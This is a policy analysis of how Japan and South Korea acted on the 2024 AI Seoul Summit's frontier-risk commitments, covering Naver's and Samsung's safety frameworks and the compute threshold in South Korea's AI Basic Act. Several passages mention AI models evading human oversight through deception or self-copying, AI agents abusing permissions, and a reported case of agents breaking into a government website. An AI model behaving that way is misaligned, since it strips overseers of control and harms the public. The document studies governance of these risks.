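# Japan and South Korea on frontier AI risk since the 2024 Seoul summit

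## What Japan and South Korea signed at Seoul in May 2024

South Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments, AI companies and researchers, on 21 and 22 May 2024. National leaders met online on the first day, and ministers met in Seoul on the second. They discussed the severe harm that the most capable AI models might do, how to encourage innovation, and how to share the benefits of AI. Japan and South Korea signed everything that governments signed there: a declaration by leaders, an annex to it on the science of AI safety, and a longer statement by ministers. Sixteen AI companies, two of them Korean, made separate safety promises.

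None of these texts is a treaty, and a government that ignored them would face no penalty. They matter because they show what each government was willing to sign before American and British policy changed in 2025.

### Frontier AI, frontier risk and training compute

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and answer questions, while a narrow system does one job, such as reading X-rays. The companies at Seoul defined frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models" (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, available from AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents). This definition depends on what other models can do, so a model that was at the frontier in May 2024 was well behind it two years later.

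Not everyone defines "frontier AI" this way. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists competing views: some authors define it by capability relative to other models, some add danger to public safety as a criterion, some use the amount of computation, and some dismiss the notion as hype. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the scientific evidence, first gives a comparison similar to the one made at Seoul, then adopts a looser working definition, "particularly capable general-purpose AI".

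Frontier risk is the risk of severe harm from frontier AI models. The usual examples are help with making weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control, where a system acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it and they cannot correct or stop it. Biased credit decisions and faked videos are also AI risks, but less capable systems can cause them. A government can therefore work on AI risk without addressing frontier risk.

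Lawmakers want a number they can write into a statute, and many have chosen training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), a paper on using such numbers in regulation, defines it as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that may pose "systemic risk". South Korea's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. Ten thousand chips, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 116 days of continuous work to reach it.

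*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". It says compute is less directly tied to harm than a model's capabilities are, and is useful mainly because it is fairly easy to count. *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends that regulators count the large initial training run but not later fine-tuning, so that nobody has to measure again after each adjustment. It acknowledges, however, that fine-tuning can raise a model's capabilities considerably.

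### From Bletchley to Seoul

The Seoul meeting grew out of one at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, where twenty-eight countries, including Japan, South Korea and China, and the EU endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They saw a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" in the most capable models, were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and worried that systems might not do what people intended. They also asked one another to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, and accepted that national approaches might differ. South Korea agreed to co-host a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person summit (UK government, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI*, 2023). By April 2024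 the virtual summit had been expanded into a two-day meeting, with ministers travelling to Seoul. The Korean science minister, Lee Jong-Ho, hoped for cooperation on "not only AI safety but also AI innovation and inclusion" (UK government, *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*, 2024).

### The leaders' declaration and its annex

Japan and South Korea signed the *Seoul Declaration for Safe, Innovative and Inclusive AI* (2024) at the AI Seoul Summit, along with Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. China, which had endorsed the Bletchley text, was not in this smaller group.

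The declaration commits its signatories to little. The leaders "recognize the importance of interoperability" between national AI rules, meaning that the rules can work alongside one another. They continue to support the code of conduct for developers of advanced AI that came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. They "recognize the particular responsibility" of companies that build and deploy frontier AI, and "note" the promises those companies had made. They also "support existing and ongoing efforts" to set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test models and research their risks, but a country with no institute and no plan for one could sign without breaching the declaration. The text sets no deadlines, requires no reporting and creates no body to monitor compliance.

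Nor did the leaders name a single severe risk. The word "frontier" occurs in one of the nine paragraphs.

From its title onwards, the declaration groups safety with innovation and inclusivity. The leaders called the three "inter-related goals", and most of the later paragraphs deal with subjects such as closing digital divides, cultural and gender diversity, sustainable development and work with the UN. The Bletchley text already had a sentence about innovation, but as a qualification to an agenda on frontier risk, whereas the Seoul text gave innovation equal standing with safety. South Korea was not solely responsible for this change. The British government, which had run Bletchley as a safety summit, co-chaired the leaders' session at Seoul and agreed to the wording.

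In *Opening Remarks by President Yoon Suk Yeol at the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), Yoon told the other leaders that he was hosting them "to expand the scope of our discussion to include AI innovation and inclusivity". The dangers he named were a widening digital divide and fake news made with deepfakes. But he listed safety first among his three aims, and he promised a Korean AI Safety Institute that would be "a node of the global network". Disinformation had also been his theme at Bletchley, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily's *Yoon warns that disinformation can threaten freedom at AI Safety Summit* (2023).

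Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, could not attend live and sent a video. In *AI Seoul Summit Leaders' Session, Video Message by KISHIDA Fumio* (Kishida, 2024), his one example of a risk that needed international governance was disinformation. He spent much of the message on the Hiroshima process, which he called complementary to the Seoul one, and he mentioned the AI Safety Institute that Japan had set up in February 2024. Nothing in either leader's speech indicated that weapons or loss of control were on the agenda. However, both speeches were short and ceremonial, not full statements of policy.

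In the annex, published by the UK government as the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the same eleven signatories set out a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners" to speed up the science of AI safety. They listed steps that "may include" sharing information about models and their risks, monitoring harms and incidents, and building tests and data sets together. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reported that the governments had agreed to launch a network of safety institutes, which is firmer than an ambition to develop one. The annex is not binding and mentions no particular severe risk, but it is in some ways more useful than the declaration because outsiders can later check whether an institute exists, whether it joined the network, and whether it tested anything with the others.

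### The ministers' statement

On the second day of the AI Seoul Summit, Japan, South Korea, 25 other countries and the EU adopted the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which contained the specific language about severe risk. This group was much wider than the leaders' group and included Chile, India, Kenya and Saudi Arabia. China took part in the discussions but did not sign, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

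The ministers named two severe risks. One is a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model with the "capability or propensity to evade human oversight", whether by getting round its safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by copying and adapting itself without human permission. A propensity is something a model tends to do even when nobody asks for it, so the ministers were allowing for a danger that needs no malicious user. These paragraphs do not mention cyberattacks, although the governments at Bletchley had singled out cybersecurity.

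They also took on more than the leaders had:

- They recognised "our role to establish frameworks for managing risks" from frontier models that are commercially or publicly available in their own jurisdictions.
- They recognised an "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed at home, where those models could pose severe risks.
- They planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify thresholds, the points at which a model's risks would be severe unless somebody took precautions.

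The promise about frameworks matters more for Japan and South Korea because it covers the deployment and use of models, including the American systems that people in both countries use. The promise about external evaluations covers only models developed at home, and in May 2024 the leading models were developed elsewhere.

The British government overstated the result on thresholds when its press release described countries as "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". The ministers signed only a plan to collaborate, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the next summit, in France. Like the declaration, the statement is not binding, so a government would break no promise if no proposals appeared. Even so, the ministers who signed it accepted in writing that frontier models might help with mass-casualty weapons or escape human oversight,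 and that governments had work to do on these risks.

It is hard to tell how much this meant in Tokyo. Japan sent a parliamentary vice-minister, Nishida Shoji, while South Korea's science minister co-chaired. According to *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, he introduced the Japanese institute, expressed hope for a risk assessment standard that would work across borders, and described the progress of the group of countries that back the Hiroshima process. The ministry's summary of his remarks does not mention weapons or loss of control.

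### The companies' promises

The strongest language at Seoul came from the sixteen companies that originally signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, Inflection AI and xAI. The others were Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France and Zhipu.ai from China. No Japanese company was among them. More organisations had joined by 7 February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

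Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the French summit. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks "would be deemed intolerable", explain how the company chose them, and describe what it would do if a model reached or passed one. The company would also assess risks before releasing a model. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, it would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all".

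The companies call the commitments voluntary. The commitments do not name specific severe risks. A company may define its thresholds by capability, estimated risk, the safeguards in place or other factors, with input from its home government "as appropriate". So its promise not to build a model depends on thresholds it sets itself.

South Korea's government had announced the companies' AI safety commitments together with the British government. Naver and Samsung have their headquarters in South Korea, so they were to share with its government, where appropriate, details they could not publish. Japan took part as one of eleven signatories that "note" the commitments.

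Some who welcomed the pledges expected laws to follow. In the UK government's release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said the pledge would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", and Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, saw it as a foundation for "concrete domestic regulation". In the same release, Minister Lee expected companies to put effective safety measures in place and hoped they would cooperate with the future safety institute, but he did not mention a law.

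### Three readings, and what would tell them apart

In January 2025 the Trump administration revoked President Biden's main executive order on AI safety. In February the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration. By June both countries had removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes and were putting national security and competitiveness first.

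One reading of Japanese and Korean policy since Seoul is that both governments accepted in 2024 that frontier models could do severe harm, then relaxed their policies after Washington and London did. The ministers' statement is the best evidence that they had accepted the risk.

The commitment may also have been weak all along. The two governments signed mild texts, perhaps for the sake of their standing and with little worry about the risks, and may then have carried on as they had planned. Some evidence from before Seoul supports this. According to *MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance* (2023), the account of Bletchley by South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT, the Korean delegation told its partners there that it wanted "minimal regulation", so as not to hold back industry. Japan's government also chose guidance, issuing its AI Guidelines for Business in April 2024,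 a month before the summit and nine months before the American change.

Finally, the commitment may have continued in another form. The Bletchley text allowed for national differences, and Kishida presented the Hiroshima code as complementing the Seoul agenda. A government that works through guidance, company reports and technical tests may have the same aim as one that passes a strict law. This reading is also the easiest to claim, since almost any activity with "safety" in its title could count as evidence. The test is whether the measures cover the same models and harms as the original commitment.

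Six kinds of evidence help to separate the readings.

| Evidence | Suggests retreat | Suggests weak commitment from the start | Suggests commitment in another form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A legal duty on the most capable models | The government drafted or passed one, then cut it back | The government never seriously proposed one | A working substitute covers the same models |
| Whether the duty catches any model | Officials raised the line or narrowed the count | The line stood above every known model from the first draft | Companies below the line report on severe risks anyway |
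| Enforcement | Officials planned inspections and fines, then dropped them | The law never gave officials those powers | Officials get information and fixes from companies by other means |
| Staff and money for testing | Budgets fell after an early rise | The institute never had the means to test a frontier model | Resources for severe-risk tests grew, whatever the law required |
| Severe risks in official texts | They dropped out of later documents | They appeared only in texts drafted with other governments | They stayed, or came back, in domestic plans |
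| Date of any change | After January 2025 | Before January 2025, or no change at all | The instruments changed and the risks they address did not |

A compute threshold that covers no models one year can cover several the next, because training runs keep growing. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, Inside Privacy's summary of the international report. Any claim that no models meet South Korea's threshold therefore needs a date and an explanation of how officials count compute.

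Dates can also mislead about American influence. South Korea's legislature passed the AI Basic Act, including its compute-based duty, in December 2024, a few weeks before the change of administration in Washington, but the government filled in the details afterwards. A single law can therefore reflect decisions made both before and after the change. Because laws take a long time to draft, a policy change after January 2025 doesn't prove American influence. It is safer to conclude that Washington's turn was not the cause when a government was already soft on AI risk before then.

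Where official statements and budgets disagree, budgets deserve more weight, because paying testers every year is a larger commitment than mentioning biological weapons in a statement. The statements are still informative, since so little was said about such risks at Seoul. A Japanese or Korean plan from 2025 or 2026 that mentions weapons or loss of control goes further than either country's leader did in his speech to the summit.

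## What South Korea did with the Seoul summit's outcomes

The South Korean government kept the promises that required it to build or join something. Its safety institute belongs to the international network and is helping to spread the scientific report that governments had agreed to support at Bletchley. There was less progress on the promises about limits on dangerous models. Ministers do not seem to have produced the shared risk thresholds they planned. Two Korean companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Naver published a framework on severe risks, but its new one, written two years later, leaves out loss of control. Samsung's framework covers the everyday safety of AI in consumer devices.

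### The institute, the network and the scientific report

Yoon had promised the other leaders a Korean AI Safety Institute in May 2024. The National Assembly gave it a legal basis on 26 December 2024 by passing the AI Basic Act. The OECD lists the institute among the bodies the Act provides for. Kim Myuhng-Ju, the institute's director, quotes the relevant article in a 2025 slide deck, *Toward a Safer Global AI Ecosystem and Digital Citizenship*. Under that article, the science minister "may operate" an institute to protect people's lives, bodies and property from AI risks. The Act allows the institute but doesn't require it, so a minister could close it without breaking the law. Its tasks under the Act include analysing risks, researching test methods, working with foreign counterparts and supporting the safety duty for very large models.

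Kim includes severe risks in the institute's scope. He reproduces the risk categories of the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which lists loss of control under malfunctions and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons under malicious use. He also presents safety as a service to industry. In his diagram of the institute's work, evaluations and guidelines lead to safer adoption of AI by companies and to "G3" competitiveness, a place among the world's top three AI powers. He also calls the institute the "AI Sherpa Institute".

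The international network launched in 2024, and Kim lists ten members, including South Korea and Japan. Nine of them are among the eleven signatories of the Seoul annex, with only Germany and Italy missing. The tenth, Kenya, had signed only the ministers' statement at Seoul. As an example of the Korean institute's international work, Kim gives a test of hacking ability built on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. South Korea therefore meets the basic checks that the annex made possible, because its institute exists, has joined the network, and has done some testing work with others. How much the institute can test depends on its staff and money.

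Supporting the scientific report was an easier promise, and it predated the Seoul summit. Countries agreed at Bletchley in November 2023 to support Yoshua Bengio in leading what became the International AI Safety Report. An interim version came out in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly. On 15 May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the Korea Development Institute (KDI), a government-funded think tank, presented the 2026 edition at the British Embassy in Seoul. Kim announces in KDI's *'2026 International AI Safety Report' Presentation and Discussion Event Held* (2026) that a Korean edition is in preparation, with 26 domestic cases matched to the report's structure. The cases cover areas such as technical safeguards, risk management, misuse and ways to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that models make up. This support takes little effort, but it will give Korean officials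 and companies the report's evidence in their own language.

### The thresholds that ministers planned

The ministers had hoped to have proposals for shared risk thresholds ready for the French summit in February 2025, but they do not appear to have produced a joint proposal.

South Korean law sets a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute to determine which developers have a safety duty. But the ministers wanted to know how dangerous a model could be before somebody had to act, which can't be determined from a count of operations.

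That left the companies to set their own limits. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI developers manage risk. They checked whether each framework set a risk tolerance, the maximum risk a company will accept, expressed for example as economic damage from cyberattacks or deaths from a chemical or biological attack. All twelve scored below 25% on this criterion. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. Several also judged risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. More than a year after Seoul, neither the governments nor the companies had set clear limits.

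### Who signed, and who published

No Japanese company joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments after Seoul either. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counts four companies that joined after the original sixteen. Based on the lists in Stelling and colleagues, these were Magic and NVIDIA from the United States and 01.AI and MiniMax from China. Unlike South Korea's government, which had two domestic signatories, Japan's had none to hold to the Seoul promises.

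Fourteen companies, six of them Korean and none Japanese, signed the Seoul AI Business Pledge on 22 May 2024 (The Korea Times, 2024). The pledge is easy to confuse with the commitments, which date from the same week. In the pledge's opening, the signatories acknowledge their responsibilities in "fostering the AI industry ecosystem and creating new added value" (AI Seoul Summit, 2024). Samsung signed both texts, so the difference between them matters in its case.

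The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, found days after the Paris summit that most of the original sixteen signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not fully met the commitments. By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories, including Naver but not Samsung, had published frameworks that both METR and SaferAI counted.

### Naver's first framework

Naver runs South Korea's best-known search engine and trains its own language models under the name HyperCLOVA X. It published a framework on 17 June 2024, less than four weeks after the summit and well before the deadline. Naver (2024) named two risks, loss of control and misuse. It defined loss of control as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species", and its main example of misuse was biochemical weapons. This account of frontier risk was strikingly direct for a search and shopping company, and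 much more specific than Yoon's speech to the summit.

To address loss of control, Naver aimed to assess frontier AI systems every three months, and sooner if their performance had risen sixfold. It suggested training compute as an indicator but did not explain how to measure a sixfold rise. It also promised to "look for signs of alarm" without saying what those signs would be or what it would do if it found them.

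The treatment of misuse was more complete. Naver asked whether a system served a general or a special purpose, and whether its need for safety guardrails was low or high. The answers determined what the company would do:

- With a general purpose and a low need, Naver would deploy the system and monitor it afterwards.
- With a general purpose and a high need, it would withhold deployment until it had taken additional safety measures.
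- With a special purpose and a low need, it would open the system only to authorised users.
- With a special purpose and a high need, it would not deploy the system.

This is a real stopping condition, but it is narrower than the Seoul pledge, which covers development as well as deployment. Naver gave no test score or capability that defined a "high" need, so staff also had to decide that for themselves. The board or its risk management committee made the final decisions.

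Stelling and colleagues gave this first framework 10%. Of the twelve they scored, only Cohere's was lower, at 8%. The median was 18%, and Anthropic's was highest at 34%. Naver received 7% for identifying risks, 7% for analysing and evaluating them, 8% for treating them and 17% for governance, where the median was 20%.

These marks are for what Naver wrote down, judged on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The graders call their benchmark aspirational and accept that a careful company with a short document will score badly. They also gave firm commitments more credit than vague ones, which lowers the score of a text full of goals and intentions. But the companies at Seoul promised to publish and explain their thresholds, so grading the published text is fair.

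### Naver's second framework

On 7 July, Naver published *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026), which refers to the company's first framework as a "Beta". Naver now organises its safety work around services such as its AI shopping agent. It says it made this change because it is building AI into more of its products, because those products increasingly combine several models, some from other companies, and because the AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026.

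The new framework covers three groups to protect (users, members of society and the "AI service ecosystem") and three kinds of harm (harm to life and physical safety, harm to economic value, and unjust discrimination). Naver says it built this list on the misuse risks in the first framework. The new framework no longer includes loss of control, the example of biochemical weapons, the three-month schedule or the sixfold trigger.

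Naver has also changed its decision rule. Its highest category is now a service with a high impact in a "special domain". Naver defines special domains by reference to high-impact AI, the AI Basic Act's class for sensitive uses such as health or credit. The company assesses such a service's impact before launch and continues testing it afterwards. No combination of impact and domain leads to "do not deploy". Naver says it will use test results to determine whether a service meets its safety standards, but does not say what happens if a service fails.

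There is a reasonable case for the change. A model that behaves well alone can cause harm inside a product, so a company that uses other firms' models has to check the model and product together. Naver's own models probably fall short of the Seoul definition of frontier AI, so a quarterly check for human disempowerment may have seemed disproportionate. Oversight is also clearer than before. In March 2026 Naver set up an AI Safety Center to support and supervise the service teams, with the board making the final decisions.

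Naver has not explained why loss of control disappeared from its new framework. The 2024 text is still on its website, with the new AI Safety Center as its manager, so the old checks may continue even though the new framework does not mention them. If they have ended, Naver has moved away from the Seoul commitments around the time South Korea's law came into force. The law influenced the new framework, which adopts the Act's category for sensitive uses but includes nothing that corresponds to the Act's duty for very large models.

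### Samsung's framework

Samsung Electronics met the deadline with a different kind of document, a five-page *AI Safety Framework* for on-device AI, the models that run on phones and other consumer electronics. Samsung uses public benchmarks to test each model for toxicity, bias, truthfulness and general reliability, and compares it with reference models. A red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, works in an isolated environment and reports to the developers, who may retrain the model or choose a safer one. The framework also describes how Samsung checks data for quality and privacy problems.

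All this is sensible for a phone maker, but it is not what the companies promised at Seoul. Samsung names no catastrophic risk, sets no capability threshold, and describes no result that would stop it from developing or releasing a model. It plans further testing only when an evaluation has found weaknesses in a model.

Samsung's account helps explain this. In *AI Ethics*, the company says it fulfilled its commitments under the Seoul AI Business Pledge by announcing the framework, among other steps, and it links this to the Paris summit of February 2025. The pledge was the weaker of the two texts Samsung had signed. Outside reviewers have given the framework little attention. METR left Samsung off its list of published frontier policies, and Stelling and colleagues neither graded the framework nor listed Samsung among the six companies they said had published nothing.

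The document has no date or version number, so it is hard to tell whether Samsung has revised it. Samsung last updated the page that links to it on 26 June 2026.

### From Yoon to Lee

The National Assembly impeached President Yoon, who had hosted the summit, on 14 December 2024 for declaring martial law. Twelve days later it passed the AI Basic Act with the support of the Democratic Party, which held the majority. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon in April 2025, and the Democratic Party's Lee Jae-myung won the election that June. His government let the Act take effect on schedule, though with a grace period for fines.

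Lee focused on building AI capacity. On 1 October 2025 he met the leaders of Samsung, SK and OpenAI, and the two Korean groups joined Stargate, OpenAI's programme to build AI data centres. OpenAI's *South Korea Economic Blueprint* (2025) presents the announcement as a hallmark of Korea's AI ambitions, though OpenAI has a stake in the deal.

The fullest statement of his government's priorities is the Korean AI Action Plan for 2026 to 2028, *대한민국 인공지능행동계획* (2026), which the National AI Strategy Committee released in February 2026. Its aim is to make South Korea one of the top three AI powers. The committee, which began work in September 2025, drew up 99 tasks and 326 recommendations to ministries in twelve areas, none of which has safety in its title. The areas include computing infrastructure, talent, AI models, regulatory reform, industry, defence and culture.

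The largest projects aim to build AI capability. The committee wants the science ministry to secure at least 50,000 advanced AI chips by the end of 2028, two years sooner than the government had planned. It also wants a national superintelligence institute by the end of 2026, to work on artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks) and other technologies that could change the global balance of power in AI. The committee's list of what the institute will need includes top researchers, money, independence and changes to the law, but not research on how to control such systems.

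The plan does cover severe risks, under security. The committee asks the National Intelligence Service to work with the disease control, nuclear safety, defence and other authorities, using new technology and international cooperation to address CBRN threats that AI might cause. It asks the science ministry and the privacy regulator to prepare measures by the end of 2026 against AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that malfunction, abuse their permissions or get round rules. These problems resemble, on a smaller scale, the evasion of human oversight that worried the ministers at Seoul. The intelligence service is also to build a red-teaming system for AI in the public sector by mid-2027.

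Yoon mentioned neither weapons nor loss of control in his speech to the summit, so on paper Lee's government has gone further. There is little sign that the change of president brought a retreat from safety. Yoon's government had already announced the top-three goal in September 2024, and its officials had argued for minimal regulation since Bletchley. Lee put more money and organisation behind the goal. His plan, which has 326 recommendations, covers the weapons risk in one sentence and assigns it to the country's intelligence agency.

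| Promise | Korean action | Latest known state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| National safety institute | The Assembly wrote it into the AI Basic Act in December 2024 | Operating; the law permits it but does not require it |
| International network of institutes | The Korean institute joined | Active member |
| Shared thresholds for severe risk | Ministers planned proposals before the Paris summit | No agreed thresholds |
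| Company framework: Naver | Published in June 2024, new version in July 2026 | New version leaves out loss of control and has no "do not deploy" rule |
| Company framework: Samsung | Announced around the Paris summit of February 2025 | Covers consumer devices, with no severe risks, thresholds or stopping condition |
| Support for the International AI Safety Report (agreed at Bletchley) | The institute began a Korean edition with 26 domestic cases | In preparation in May 2026 |

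## South Korea's safety duty for models above 10^26 operations

Article 32 of the AI Basic Act is the part of South Korean law closest to the Seoul summit's agenda. It places a safety duty on the companies behind the largest models, with training computation as one of the criteria. At the summit, companies had only promised to manage the risks of such models. But in the week the Act took effect, the government said that no model in the world met the criteria.

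### What a covered company has to do

The law firm Baker Botts describes four layers of rules in *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* (2025). The Act creates the duty, and the enforcement decree determines which AI it covers. A notice from MSIT is meant to tell companies how to comply. A guideline, the only non-binding layer, adds methods, examples and forms.

MSIT published the guideline on 22 January 2026, the day the Act took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* (2026). It had still not issued the notice in August, when it was consulting on a draft. BSA, a software industry lobby group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, submitted comments that quote much of that draft (BSA, 2026). BSA wanted the notice delayed, so its complaints deserve somewhat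 less weight, but the clauses it quotes show what MSIT was proposing.

The duty applies to "AI business operators", which the law firm Cooley describes as companies that develop and provide AI or build it into their products or services. The Act also covers foreign companies whose systems affect users or markets in South Korea, so the duty could apply to xAI as well as Naver. A foreign company with no Korean office must appoint a local agent to handle official inquiries and safety reports if it meets any of several size thresholds, such as an average of a million daily users in the country.

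The Act does not apply to AI used solely for national defence or national security. According to ZwillGen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, it also excludes internal use for experiments, testing or reference. A developer that trains a very large model and runs it only in its own laboratory might therefore have no duties under the Act, even though the model could evade human control before release.

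A covered company must identify, assess and reduce the risks its AI creates at every stage of the AI's life cycle. It must also set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science minister. Officials can fine a company that fails to do this only if it ignores a corrective order.

MSIT has changed its definition of risk. Its September 2025 draft notice defined risk as the possibility that using an AI system would infringe fundamental rights or endanger public safety, and counted only technically foreseeable cases, according to Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025). The August 2026 draft defines it by how likely an AI is to harm someone's life, body or fundamental rights, and how severe that harm could be. According to the Korean version of BSA's filing, the new definition applies across the whole life cycle.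 The earlier definition covered only risks from use, so the new one is better suited to dangers that appear during training, such as a model learning to deceive its testers.

Neither definition mentions weapons or loss of control. A developer worried that its model could help someone make a pathogen would have to apply the general wording and estimate how likely such help was and how many people might die. The 2025 drafts were a little more specific. Baker Botts says they extended to misuse and autonomy, and that the draft guideline described good practice for red-teaming. But neither Baker Botts nor Bae, Kim & Lee mentions a level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back, as the companies had promised to do at Seoul.

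MSIT has made its draft rules on reporting incidents stricter. The 2025 draft gave a company seven days to report a serious incident. Under the August 2026 draft, the company must send a first report within 24 hours of learning of the incident. It then has seven days from that first report to report on its initial response, and 15 days from the first report to send a final one. The final report must give the cause, the scale of harm, the follow-up measures and a plan to prevent a repeat. MSIT defines an incident as a case in which "a risk is actually realized", or serious harm to public safety arises, because of an AI malfunction or a similar cause.

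BSA reasonably objects that this definition is too vague. Fundamental rights under the Korean constitution include privacy, property and freedom of occupation, so fairly minor errors might count. The definition may also miss incidents that matter. According to Kim Dong-won's 2026 ZDNet Korea article, *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, the Australian government says OpenAI notified it in September 2026 that AI agents had broken into a government website. It is unclear whether a company would have to report a similar break-in under the Korean draft, because it might injure nobody and the agents might be working exactly as built.

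The 2025 draft required a company to make routine filings within three months of confirmation that its system was covered, within one month of a material change or a new risk, and every year thereafter. These filings go to the minister. Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025), which compares the Act with the EU's, says the requirement is "not strictly a transparency obligation for the end-user". Outsiders may therefore be unable to compare what a company tells MSIT with the framework it published after Seoul.

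### The three conditions

The National Assembly left the compute threshold to the government, as Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* explains. Under the enforcement decree, the duty applies only when all of these are true:

- **Compute:** the AI's cumulative training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP.
- **Technology:** the company has built and operates it with the most advanced AI technology.
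- **Risk:** it may have a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety and fundamental rights.

MSIT said it chose 10^26 after considering foreign rules and advances in technology. *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), its press release on the draft, cites the EU's figure of 10^25 and California's of 10^26. The English translation of the release mistakenly describes the threshold as operations "per second", and others have repeated the error. The threshold is the total number of operations over the whole of training. A cluster of 100,000 leading chips performs at most about 10^20 operations a second, a millionth of what the mistaken version would require.

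Lawyers and lobbyists have described the test differently. Baker Botts wrote in 2025 that the duty covered systems above 10^26 FLOP "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk", which would mean a system could be covered without passing the compute threshold. BSA lists all three conditions but says a few paragraphs later that any AI above the threshold is covered. MSIT's release supports requiring all three conditions, since a system that reaches 10^26 FLOP must still meet criteria for technology and risk. Kim also reports that all three must be met.

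The compute condition is the only one outsiders can check with numbers. The risk condition is especially unclear. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes it as a risk to the safety and fundamental rights of users, while ZwillGen describes it as systemic risk. These are different risks, since a biological attack planned with a chatbot's help could harm people who don't use it. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (Lee 2026), a Stimson Center analysis, says the standard for "high-performance" AI, the usual name for AI covered by Article 32, is "not yet clear".

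It is also unsettled whether the duty applies to a model or to a system, meaning a product built around one or more models. BSA points out that one language model can be used in hundreds of systems, such as translation apps and chatbots. The choice between model and system affects whether the risk condition is met, because a translation app is unlikely to cause broad and serious harm, however much compute went into its model. If officials assess the model instead, they have to consider everything people could do with it, including uses that a particular app blocks.

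### How much computing reaches 10^26

Total compute is the number of chips multiplied by each chip's top speed, the share of that speed it achieves in practice, and the training time. For example, a developer might use 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations a second. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, so this example assumes they achieve 35% of their top speed.

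Together, 100,000 chips perform 3.5 × 10^19 useful operations a second, so they take about 33 days to reach 10^26 operations. With 1,000 chips, the same run takes about nine years.

| H100 chips, at 35% of top speed | Time to 10^25 FLOP (EU) | Time to 10^26 FLOP (South Korea) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 11 months | 9 years |
| 10,000 | 33 days | 11 months |
| 50,000 | 7 days | 66 days |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 33 days |

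A Korean company with a few thousand chips is therefore very unlikely to reach the threshold by training a model from scratch, though it could reach the EU's threshold within a few months. Newer chips are faster than the H100 and would shorten these times. The Korean government plans to have 50,000 advanced chips by 2028, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months if one developer had them all. If several developers shared them, each would need longer to reach the threshold.

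A company can also cross the threshold by building on someone else's model, because MSIT's August 2026 draft counts "any training-related computation, including data pre-processing and fine-tuning". *Training Compute Thresholds* had recommended leaving fine-tuning out.

Suppose a foreign developer trains a model with 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the threshold, and a Korean company adds 5 × 10^24, bringing the total to 1.01 × 10^26. The added training would take 1,000 chips about five and a half months. If the other two conditions hold and the change counts as a "substantial modification", the Korean company owes the full duty and the original developer owes none. Companies may also leave out of the total any computation that made no "substantial contribution" to the AI's capabilities. MSIT had not defined either term.

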